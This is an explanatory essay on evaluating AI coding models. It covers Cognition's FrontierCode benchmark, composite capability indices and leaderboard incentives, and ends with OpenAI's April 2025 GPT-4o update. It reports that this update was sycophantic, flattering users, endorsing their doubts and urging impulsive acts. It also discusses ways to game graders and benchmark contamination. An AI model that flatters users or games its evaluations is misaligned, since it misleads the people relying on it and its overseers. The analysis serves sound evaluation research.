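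Unlike in METR's study, hardly anyone independent reviewed the code. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developers who submitted them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge is weak evidence of quality when the person who wants the code also approves it. Developers were also already merging more than 90% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. The title's claim about work done is therefore stronger than the evidence.

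Having maintainers read every patch from each new model would be slow and expensive. The AI company Cognition has tried to avoid this with a benchmark called FrontierCode. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, maintainers define in advance what they would merge.

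## FrontierCode: tests, human-written rubrics and an automated judge in one score

FrontierCode turns a maintainer's review into a list of criteria that software can apply to any number of patches, so grading a new model takes no expert work. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published it in June 2026, after METR (2026) had found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 programmers who maintain those projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task and at least 6,000 hours in total.

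A model receives the project's code, a short task description and the project's guidelines for tests and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, where annotators added a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. Cognition wants the model to work out what the maintainer would expect, as a human contributor has to.

### Six kinds of check

The tasks have about 3,000 criteria between them, or around 20 each. Every criterion uses one of six methods.

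| Method | What happens | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | The harness adds the maintainer's tests to the project and runs them | All the tests pass |
| Command | The harness runs a command, such as a build or a style check | The command ends without an error |
| Reversed tests | The harness runs the agent's own tests on the old code | The tests fail |
| Adapted tests | A language model fits the maintainer's tests to the agent's code, and the harness runs them | The adapted tests pass |
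| Scope limits | The harness checks which files changed and by how much | The change stays within the limits |
| Automated judge | A language model reads the patch and answers a written question about it | The judge's score reaches a threshold |

Injected tests work like SWE-bench's and, like them, can reject a correct solution because it uses a different function name. Commands catch code that doesn't compile, violates the project's formatting rules or breaks an existing feature, but they don't show whether the new code does what the task asked.

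Reversed tests check the tests that the agent wrote by running them on the old code, where they have to fail. Maintainers usually want a bug fix to include a test that would catch the bug if it came back, and such a test fails on code that still has the bug. An empty test that always passes doesn't meet this criterion. But a test that calls a function introduced by the patch will also fail on the old code, because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test never checks the function's result. The method is therefore more informative for bug fixes than for new features.

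Adapted tests address the problem of the "get_annotation" function in SWE-bench Verified, whose name no model could have guessed. A tool called mutagent uses a language model to change details such as names and error messages in the tests or the submitted code until the two match. The tests then run normally. The language model may loosen a test too much, as Claude sometimes did for Aggarwal and Hu. It could also accidentally fix a bug in the submitted code.

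Scope limits discourage an agent from rewriting code unrelated to the task. The maintainer can list the files that a patch may change, cap the number of changed lines, or have a language model check that an edit stays inside one function. A tight cap can reject a good patch that is organised differently from what the maintainer expected.

The automated judge applies roughly 60% of the criteria, mostly those on matters such as readability and the project's conventions. Automated judges are still sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, such as tone. Cognition's launch post doesn't name the judge model, so readers can't tell whether it grades patches written by models from the same developer.

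### Blockers and weights

Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch, such as a wrong result or a serious slowdown. A non-blocker is a sign of quality that the maintainer would like but might not insist on. If a patch fails any blocker, its score is zero. Otherwise,

score = total weight of the criteria it satisfies / total weight of all criteria.

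For example, if a task's weights add up to 10, a patch that fails only a readability criterion with a weight of 1 scores 90%. A patch that fails one blocker scores zero even if it satisfies everything else. Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of patches that satisfy all the blockers.

The non-blockers seem to have little effect on the results. In late June, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the full set of tasks. If the two figures come from the same runs, the patches that passed scored 93% on average (53.8 divided by 57.6). The weighted criteria for style and readability lowered the model's score by less than 4 points in total, while the blockers lowered it by 42. These figures cover only one model, but they suggest that the choice of blockers affects scores much more than the choice of weights.

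One of Cognition's examples shows how much can depend on a single blocker. The task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The model has to write a function called LOG_WARNING that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It then has to use the function for every warning in the project.

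Some warnings are several lines long. Cognition found that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called LOG_WARNING for the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to standard error. This avoids repeating the prefix, which LOG_WARNING prints each time it is called. But the maintainer wanted one call containing the whole message, and made this requirement a blocker.

Both versions print the same text, so a test that compares the program's output can't distinguish them. But if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, one version would send only the first line of each long warning to the file and the rest to the screen. A maintainer has good reason to object to this, and SWE-bench's tests would have missed it.

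However, the rule resembles the "narrow tests" that OpenAI criticised in SWE-bench Verified, because it rejects code that behaves correctly but is written another way. The instruction to use the function for every warning arguably implies the rule, though. FrontierCode gives the patch zero, the same score as one that doesn't compile, whereas in an ordinary review the maintainer would leave a comment and the programmer would correct the code in a few minutes.

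### What happens when a patch must pass every check

Requiring a patch to pass two checks reduces the number of bad patches that get through, but by how much depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes. Let p be the share of bad patches that each check accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors on those patches. The share of bad patches that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

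The first term is the overlap expected from independent checks, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. If each check accepts 20% of bad patches and their errors are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the correlation is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points, and both accept 12%. Of every 100 bad patches, the first check would then let through 20, and the second would accept 12 of those.

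Good patches have to pass both checks too. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of them, two independent checks accept only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Correlated errors help here, because the checks tend to reject the same good patches. The table assumes that half of a model's patches are good.

| | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad patches accepted | 20% | 4% | 12% |
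| Good patches accepted | 90% | 81% | 85.5% |
| Accepted patches that are good | 82% | 95% | 88% |
| The model's pass rate | 55% | 42.5% | 48.8% |

With two independent checks, a user can be much more confident that an accepted patch is good. But only 42.5% of the model's patches pass, while 50% are good. The more checks a benchmark requires, the more its scores tend to understate what models can do. If each blocker wrongly rejects 2% of good patches, independently of the others, a task with 10 blockers accepts 82% of good patches and a task with 20 accepts 67%.

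Averaging the checks has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A good patch that one of two checks wrongly rejects still gets half the marks. Adding more checks makes the marks less erratic, but however many there are, bad patches still get 20% of the marks on average, as they would with a single check. A model that always passes the judge's check but passes the tests only half the time would score 75% on an average of the two, and at most 50% if it had to pass both.

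FrontierCode uses the strict rule for essentials and averages the rest, which is close to how maintainers decide. Its methods are also different enough that some of their errors should be nearly independent. Tests run the code and the judge only reads it, so confident comments that raise the judge's score won't make a test pass.

Other errors are likely to affect several checks at once. The same maintainer writes the tests and the rubric for a task, so a case the maintainer forgot will be missing from both. Adapted tests, some scope limits and the automated judge all rely on language models, which often make the same mistakes, as those in Kohli's panels did. Cognition has not published the correlations between its checks, so the benefit of combining them is unknown.

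### Trying to beat the rubric

Before Cognition accepts a task, its author has to test the grading criteria in two ways. For what the company calls a hack report, the author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. If that solution passes, the criteria need to be stricter. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference solution, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. Devin, Cognition's agent, looks for further ways to cheat.

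This is the same search for false passes and false rejections that Yu and colleagues, and Aggarwal and Hu, carried out on SWE-bench Verified years after its tasks were written, but here it happens before anyone uses the task. It can still miss loopholes, because an author who didn't think of one while writing the criteria may not think of it while attacking them. Devin helps only if it finds loopholes that the author missed. If the author and Devin each miss 40% of the loopholes, together they miss 16% when their oversights are independent, but 28% when the correlation is 0.5.

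Testing the weights is harder because two correct patches can deserve different scores. Each author therefore writes four solutions of varying quality, intended to score anywhere from 0 to 100%. If a mediocre solution scores nearly as high as an excellent one, the author has to revise the criteria or their weights.

An experienced contributor then reviews the task, followed by a Cognition researcher, and either can send it back. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. This is the best protection against unstated requirements, since the researcher works from the same description as the model. Scale AI used a similar step when it repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

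Cognition concludes that maintainers would approve any patch that satisfies the criteria. It could test this by showing passing patches to maintainers who did not write the rubric. Even with a very good rubric, they would probably reject some of these patches, given how often METR's maintainers rejected patches written by humans.

### The 81% figure

Cognition supports its quality control with one number, which it describes in two ways in the launch post. In the summary, it reports that FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro. Later, it reports 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", counting both false positives (false passes) and false negatives (false rejections).

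An 81% cut in false passes can mean a much smaller cut in total errors. For example, a benchmark might make 10 false passes and 20 false rejections in every 100 grades. Cutting the false passes by 81% leaves 1.9. If the false rejections stay at 20, total errors fall from 30 to 21.9, a reduction of 27%. Cutting all errors by 81% would leave 5.7. The difference matters because any grader can reduce its false passes by becoming stricter, and would have none if it rejected every patch.

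The post says the result comes from an "analysis of agent trajectories" (records of agents' runs) and charts both error rates for several benchmarks. It doesn't state how many runs Cognition examined or who decided which patches were correct. If the reviewers used the standards from Cognition's own rubrics, the comparison would favour FrontierCode. No outside group appears to have repeated the measurement, which would require access to the private tasks.

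SWE-Bench Pro was also easy to improve on, since Scale AI has since repaired or discarded many of its tasks. Whichever meaning of the 81% is right, it describes FrontierCode's advantage over the original version. FrontierCode plausibly makes fewer errors than that version did, given the effort behind each task, but the size of the improvement is not established.

A benchmark can grade every patch correctly and still have too few tasks to rank models reliably, so the lower error rate isn't enough to support Cognition's inference that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking available. In the first results on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 13.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. For a score of 13.4% on 50 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks can be as large as 4.8 points. The 7-point lead is therefore only suggestive, though Opus 4.8 also led on the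 larger sets.

The way Cognition chooses which scores to report adds a smaller bias. It runs each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and publishes the average score from the best-scoring level. Choosing the highest average produces the regressional effect again. If a model has five equally good levels and each average has a standard error of 1.5 points, the published score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. With two such levels, the excess is about 0.8 points. Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean very little.

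Low scores on the hardest tasks also call for some caution. Cognition's Diamond set has the 50 hardest tasks, Main adds 50 more, and Extended adds the 50 easiest. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. If its best scores on all three sets came from the same effort level, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, 55% on the middle 50 and 13% on the hardest 50.

If Cognition identified the hardest tasks by how often models failed them, Diamond will contain a higher proportion of tasks that wrongly reject good work than FrontierCode as a whole. The same selection effect applied to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. FrontierCode's tasks were checked much more thoroughly, so the proportion is probably lower than in that audit, but only an audit of the failed patches could show by how much.

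### Version 1.1 and the internet

Many of the tasks come from changes that public projects had already merged, so keeping the tasks private does not hide their solutions. Version 1.1, which Cognition introduced over the summer, includes a rule against looking up those solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rule distinguishes legitimate internet use from consulting sources that contain the solution, and any run flagged for unfair use scores zero.

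This lets agents read documentation, which Cursor's strict harness largely prevented. It also makes the score depend on one more judgement that can be wrong in either direction. Version 1.1 reports results only for Main and Extended. Before the change, Cognition warned that upcoming adjustments might slightly alter the rankings.

Copying the published solution is of limited use on some tasks because the task writers rewrote it. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solution differed from the project's own code in 60% of the original tasks and 80% of the tasks in the new version. Some of the differences correct mistakes, so code that a project has accepted is not always a reliable standard of correctness. While auditing one task, an agent found a security vulnerability in the project's merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after a human review.

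### Version 2.0: more blockers and larger tasks

Version 2.0 came out on 27 October 2026. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and include security patches and performance improvements. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Tasks also have 43% more blockers. The table shows eight models' scores in percent, each at its best effort level.

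| Model | Version 1.1 | Rank among the eight | Version 2.0 | Rank among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 1 | 45.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 2 | 42.8 | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 3 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 4 | 28.6 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 5 | 26.3 | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 6 | 24.3 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 7 | 17.7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 8 | 19.3 | 7 |

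The two sets of scores are on different scales, so only comparisons within one version are meaningful. Opus 5.5's 9-point drop does not mean that it got worse at programming, or that the new tasks are 9 points harder in general, since other models' scores fell by more than 26 points.

Extra blockers alone would lower the scores and widen the relative gaps between models. If one model meets each blocker with a probability of 95% and another with 90%, independently each time, they pass 70% and 48% of tasks with 7 blockers each. With 10 blockers per task, which is 43% more, they pass 60% and 35%. The ratio between their pass rates rises from about 1.5 to 1.7, although neither model has changed.

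Cognition points out that version 2.0 separates the models more clearly. The gap between the best and worst of the eight is 27.8 points, compared with 10.7 in version 1.1. The order is therefore less likely to be due to chance, and the two leaders are now far ahead of the others. The wider gap doesn't show that the new criteria are fairer, because a benchmark can also spread models out by rewarding something its users don't need.

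Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, by which Cognition means meeting conditions that an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, a task may describe a bug in one part of a program when similar code nearby has the same bug. A thorough agent repairs both, as a careful programmer would.

This is close to what OpenAI called a wide test and treated as a defect, but Cognition includes such tests on purpose. Either position can be right, depending on whether a competent programmer could have inferred the requirement. It is much more reasonable to expect an agent to find a second copy of the same bug than to guess the separate feature request in the sympy task. Some cases will be borderline, and scope limits make these harder for the agent, because it must go beyond the description without changing more than the maintainer allows.

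### Cognition as examiner and competitor

Cognition has a direct commercial interest in the results. In September, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) announced its own coding model, opening with the model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, "within one point of Fable 5.1 while being 64% cheaper". Cognition is also a customer of Anthropic, one of the companies it ranks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) features Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and a co-author of the FrontierCode launch post, who has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin.

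Cognition does not appear to have arranged the published results in its own favour. Its own model, SWE-2, dropped from third to sixth among the eight models in version 2.0, seven weeks after its launch, and Cognition published the two scores side by side. The drop could mean that the company had trained SWE-2, perhaps unintentionally, to suit tasks like those in version 1.1, or that SWE-2 performs less well on long, difficult tasks.

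Results from other benchmarks fit the second explanation better. In Cognition's own comparison of seven models, SWE-2 had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 92.8%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, it scored 27.3%, about half the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. SWE-2 also beat Kimi K3, the model it is built on, on both versions of FrontierCode, so its additional training helped on more than the older tasks. Still, a company that both writes a benchmark and trains models knows what the graders check, which its competitors don't know.

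Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for other developers to tune their models to the rubric, but it also prevents the kind of audit that exposed problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can inspect only the LOG_WARNING example and a few excerpts. Epoch AI also lists the scores, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so its page does not independently confirm them.

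Cognition has offered to evaluate any developer's models, but developers who receive a score still can't check how the graders reached it. An outside group with confidential access could check the grading without exposing the tasks. It could show a random sample of passing and failing patches to maintainers who hadn't written the criteria and didn't know the scores. Comparing their verdicts with the benchmark's results would give a rate of false passes and the first independent rate of false rejections.

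## Capability indices: averaging many benchmarks into one number

While FrontierCode combines several checks on one patch, a composite index turns a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. This gives buyers a simple ranking, and a fault in one benchmark should matter less when there are many others.

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) at first summarised the model's abilities in a "Capability Index", the average of five groups of benchmark results. One of the five was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so it had a weight of 20%. Shortly after the release, people found reworded GPQA questions in the published training data, in English and in German translation.

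### How one leak affected the index

The questions were in QA-base, a dataset that made up about 0.05% of the material for the second phase of training. The consortium had meant QA-base to contain reworded questions only from the parts of 25 benchmarks that their makers had set aside for training. GPQA has no such part, but all its questions carry the default label "train" on the hosting site Hugging Face, and the consortium's software selected material by label.

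The effect on the index is clearest in a comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture as Soofi S. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, Soofi S scored 43.4% and Nemotron 33.8%. In a plain average, a gap of 9.6 points with a weight of 20% would add 1.9 points to the lead. But the index first divided each score by the best one among the models in the chart, which was about 50% for GPQA. The contribution to the lead was therefore

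20 × (43.4 − 33.8) / 50 ≈ 3.8 points.

Calculated this way, Soofi S's total lead over Nemotron was about 5.9 points, so GPQA accounted for nearly two thirds of it. Averaging only the other four groups would have given a lead of about 2.6 points. Dividing by the best score gives hard tests more weight, because a gap of 9.6 points counts twice as much when the best score is 50% as when it is 100%.

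The leak may not have caused the whole GPQA gap. Soofi S's GPQA score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the second phase of training, but its score on MMLU's science and maths questions also rose by 9.0 points and its HumanEval score by 18.3 points, so some of the GPQA improvement was probably real. The consortium had followed these scores throughout training and noticed nothing unusual, because the small quantity of reworded questions raised the GPQA score gradually.

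The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for every model. In the revised table, Soofi S is 0.6 points ahead of Nemotron in English and 4.6 ahead in German. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026), the team now checks its training data automatically against all test questions. Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, who worked on the project, sees the incident as evidence for openness, since outsiders found the leak only because the data was public. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, also tested the model on questions it had withheld and said the results held up. This was the right kind of check, though a test by an outside group would have been more convincing.

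### Weighted averages and fitted scales

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks:

index = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Anyone who knows the scores and weights can check the result. However, every model needs a score on every benchmark, and somebody has to choose the weights.

The Epoch Capabilities Index instead estimates a hidden "capability" for each model that best explains its scores. The formula has the same shape as Chatbot Arena's, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model:

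predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Software estimates all three from a large table of results, which may have gaps.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2. Model X has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 88%, which corresponds to a capability of 2. Model Y has taken only the hard one and scored 73%, which corresponds to a capability of 3. Y therefore ranks higher despite its lower score. The comparison depends on other models having taken both benchmarks, since we use their results to estimate how much harder the second one is.

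A fitted scale doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of a leak. Suppose X also takes the hard benchmark. With a capability of 2, it should score 50%, but leaked questions raise its score to 73%. If the software minimises squared errors and leaves the benchmarks' difficulties unchanged, X's estimated capability rises from 2 to about 2.9, almost level with Y. Its score of 88% on the easy benchmark, which was not leaked, does little to hold the estimate down, because scores on an easy benchmark change slowly near the top. If X had also scored 50% on four other benchmarks as hard as the leaked one, the leak would raise its estimated capability only to about 2.2. Other benchmarks therefore limit the effect of a leak mainly when their difficulty suits the model.

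It is also unclear what a fitted scale measures. Kearns found that the main hidden factor in the statistical models behind such scales often reflects the size of the language models, because larger ones tend to do better on almost everything. His alternative accounts for size separately and predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than existing methods based on scaling laws. A factor that mostly reflects size would give a buyer little help in choosing between models of similar size for a particular job.

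### What breadth protects against

If an index is a weighted average, a leak that raises one benchmark's score raises the index by that gain times the benchmark's weight. *Soft contamination*, a summary of research by Spiesberger and colleagues, reports that training on reworded benchmark questions raised a benchmark's score by up to 22 points but usually didn't help on related benchmarks. In an index of ten equally weighted benchmarks, reworded questions from one would therefore add at most about 2.2 points, while reworded questions from all ten could add as much as 22.

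Averaging many benchmarks also reduces the effect of mistakes in the evaluation harness. Droste and colleagues at first ran the Minerva maths tests with settings that cut off long solutions. Soofi S scored 9.8% on one of them, and 79.4% after the team corrected the settings. In an average of 20 equally weighted benchmarks, this error would have lowered the model's result by about 3.5 points. The same settings also reduced Nemotron's score from 64.0% to 5.6%, so much of the error would have cancelled out in a comparison of the two models.

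Random errors partly cancel too. If ten scores have independent standard errors of 3 points each, their average has a standard error of about 0.9. Correlated errors reduce this benefit, as they do with panels of judges. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors would roughly double the standard error of the average, to about 1.8.

Luck still affects the top of the ranking more than the rest. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that halving the expected excess in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks, if the models and the mix of tasks stay the same. It proposes a correction called RULER, which adjusts each score for its position in the ranking and groups models into tiers when the data can't separate them. It also advises developers to announce a new record only when their lead is larger than the expected excess. The correction deals with luck, but it would not remove the effect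 of benchmark tasks leaking into the training data.

### Diversity and stability

The more the benchmarks in an index differ, the more abilities it covers, but its ranking also becomes less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare an index to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. Some indices average the scores, and others combine the rankings from each task. For the second type, Arrow's theorem from voting theory applies. When there are at least three candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

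- If every voter prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter decides everything.

Average rank, a common way to combine rankings, violates the second condition. In the following example, model A beats model B on two of three tasks. An evaluator then adds two weak models, C and D, which beat A only on the third task.

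| | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Task 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Task 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| Average rank of A | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Average rank of B | 1.67 | 1.67 |

B is now ahead, although no result for A or B has changed. This could happen only because A beat B on some tasks and lost on others. If A had beaten B on all three, it would have stayed ahead whatever the evaluator added.

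Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and sensitivity in seven indices that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. Diversity was how much the order of the models differed between tasks. Sensitivity was how much an index was affected by irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models or changing the metric in a way that shouldn't matter. *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), the software for the measurements, gives this explanation of sensitivity. The more diverse indices were more sensitive, and the rankings in existing indices were highly unstable.

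Indices that average scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the models being compared. Soofi S's Capability Index divided each score by the best score in the chart on that benchmark. If the chart had left out the model with the best GPQA score and the next best score had been 45%, GPQA's contribution to Soofi S's lead over Nemotron would have risen from 3.8 points to 4.3.

The choice of benchmarks can matter as much as the formula. Droste and colleagues report that Soofi S had the best English coding average, calculated from HumanEval and MBPP. They list a third coding benchmark, LBPP, separately and describe it as contamination-aware. The table shows the scores in percent.

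| Benchmark | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| MBPP | 70.2 | 67.5 |
| LBPP | 31.0 | 38.1 |
| Average of the first two | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| Average of all three | 58.3 | 59.3 |

Adding LBPP to the average puts Nemotron in the lead. The consortium reports that Soofi S trails on this benchmark, but anyone who read only the average would miss it.

Even a single benchmark can combine tasks that rank models differently. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that models' rankings varied substantially between the subjects in MMLU. An evaluator could make an index more stable by choosing very similar tasks, but the index would then show little more than any one of those tasks does.

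### Where points are cheapest

A developer can raise a weighted average by improving any of its components. Suppose an index gives equal weight to a science benchmark and a test of following formatting instructions. A team needs four weeks to gain a point in science but only one week to gain a point in formatting. If it has 12 weeks, spending them all on science would raise the index by 1.5 points, while spending them all on formatting would raise it by 6.

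Tripling the weight of science relative to formatting doesn't reverse this. With weights of 75% and 25%, the same work would gain 2.25 points from science and 3 from formatting. The team should always choose the benchmark with the highest value of

weight × points gained per week.

This needn't involve cheating, since the model does get better at formatting. But the index rises by the same amount whether or not customers care about formatting. The advantage shrinks as the easy points run out, and mandatory minimum scores, like FrontierCode's blockers, would force the team to work on the model's weakest area.

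*How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares a developer who trains a model on one of the datasets in an index to a campaigner who bribes a voter to rank a candidate higher. Choosing which datasets to train on so that the model comes first overall is then the same problem as "shift bribery" in election theory.

The way an index combines results can also influence which models developers build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites work by Donahue and Raghavan on ranking models by how often they beat others. A plain win rate can lead developers to build similar models, while some weighted versions can encourage them to specialise.

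### A game with no stable outcome

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses these incentives with game theory. The benchmark's designer first chooses how to test the models. The developers then simultaneously decide how much to spend on raising their scores. Each model has an underlying quality that nobody can observe directly.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create games without one, so at least one developer always has a reason to change its strategy.

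A simplified version shows why. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and first place is worth $10 million. Whoever spends more on practising for the test wins, and they share the prize if they spend the same. If neither spends anything, either can win the whole prize by spending $1 million. The other then does better by spending $2 million, and so on. When one reaches $9 million, the other can no longer profit by outbidding it, so it does best to spend nothing. The leader then does better by cutting its spending to $1 million, and the contest starts again. No pair of fixed budgets is stable, although the developers could choose their budgets at random.

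Most of this money pays for practice that gives neither developer an advantage over the other. The spending also makes the ranking hard to interpret, because outsiders don't know how much each developer has spent.

### Giving every model the same practice

A method called tune-before-test changes these incentives. The organisers give every model the same extra training for the benchmark before ranking them. Chen and colleagues prove that, under conditions they describe as mild, the resulting game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks the models by their underlying quality.

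Suppose practice can raise any model's score by at most 15 points. Model A would score 70% without practice and has already gained 12 points from it. Model B would score 75% and has gained 2. On a normal test, A scores 82% and B scores 77%. If the organisers then train both models until neither improves further, A scores 85% and B scores 90%. A's early practice doesn't affect its final score, so its developer would have had no reason to give it that practice.

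The example assumes that the extra training is long enough to use up the gains from practice, and that both models gain about the same amount in total. If A could gain 25 points from practice instead of 15, it would finish with 95% and move ahead of B. The ranking would then depend on how well each model responds to this particular training.

Organisers would also need each model's weights or a service that lets them train it, and developers of commercial models may refuse both. An index with 10 benchmarks and 50 models would require 500 rounds of training. Each benchmark would also need practice questions from outside the test. GPQA's makers published no separate training questions, so somebody would have to write some or set aside part of the test for training.

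*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reduces the need for practice questions. Its method trains a model on one randomly chosen question from the benchmark, then trains it on the remaining questions without the answers and tests it on those same questions. GSM8K and another maths benchmark, MathQA, ranked the models quite differently before this training and much more similarly afterwards.

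Better agreement suggests that familiarity with the tests had distorted the original rankings. It doesn't prove that the new ranking is right, because both benchmarks could favour the same irrelevant quality. The method also requires organisers to be able to train the models.

Tune-before-test estimates how good a model could become with practice, which is useful to a company that will train the model further. But many buyers use a chatbot as it comes, and they need to know how it performs now, including whatever its developer has already taught it about following instructions or presenting answers. Tune-before-test doesn't measure this, even if it works perfectly.

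Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Leaderboard Incentives* and the work on diversity and stability, has also written a book on benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine, and considers them fundamentally broken but repairable. The equilibrium result supports the claim that they can be repaired, but only in theory. To test whether it holds in practice, organisers would need to run a major leaderboard this way and see whether developers stop training for the test.

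### Tasks that nobody has thought to test

Equal practice can't help with abilities that an index leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. The developer may know about others, for example from private tests. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving on anything else. The researchers prove that for any fixed set that omits some of the tasks that matter, the model that benefits the developer most can be worse for society than another it could have built.

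Their remedy is to keep the evaluator's tasks private and score the model on one drawn at random. The developer then has to prepare for every task it thinks the evaluator might use, which can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of.

How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Suppose B is the largest difference that any two models could have on one task. Truong and colleagues prove that society loses at most

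4B × (distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance),

where the distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Since no two models can differ by more than B on average, this limit is informative only when the distance is below 0.25. A developer that wrongly expects a test made up mostly of coding tasks will still concentrate on coding.

A score from one random task is also too noisy for a leaderboard, so evaluators would want to use more. But developers who see these tasks after each round learn what to expect. In the paper's model of repeated testing, the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter. After it has seen m tasks out of N possible ones, the limit on the loss is

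4B × m / (m + N).

This limit is uninformative once m reaches a third of N. The table assumes 1,000 possible tasks, a standard deviation of 20 points in a model's scores across them, and an evaluator's private collection much larger than each sample.

| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Full rounds before the limit stops being informative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 points | 333 |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 33 |
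| 50 | 2.8 points | 6 |

The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit, so a test with 50 tasks per round wouldn't necessarily fail after six rounds. But the table shows the tradeoff between precise scores and keeping developers uncertain. Replacing used questions with new ones of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because developers can still learn which kinds to expect. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can restore the right incentives over time by adding newly discovered kinds of task. That requires information from outside the benchmark, such as reports of what users need and where models fail them.

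### What an equal score can hide

Two models with the same index score can be good at different things. A model that scores 90% in maths and 60% in writing has the same average as one that scores 60% in maths and 90% in writing, but a publisher and an engineering company should choose different ones. With the separate scores, they could apply their own weights, but only to skills that the index includes. To assess skills it leaves out, such as deciding which findings matter in a report, they would need to try the models on some of their own work and grade the results.

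## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: several evaluation methods and a failed release

A company that tests a new model in several ways must decide whether to release it, even if it doesn't average the results. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after getting favourable results from most of its methods and a vague warning from one. The update was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was dishonest or bad for them. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

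The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough complaints to change the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### What each method reported

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in an early assessment, OpenAI judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

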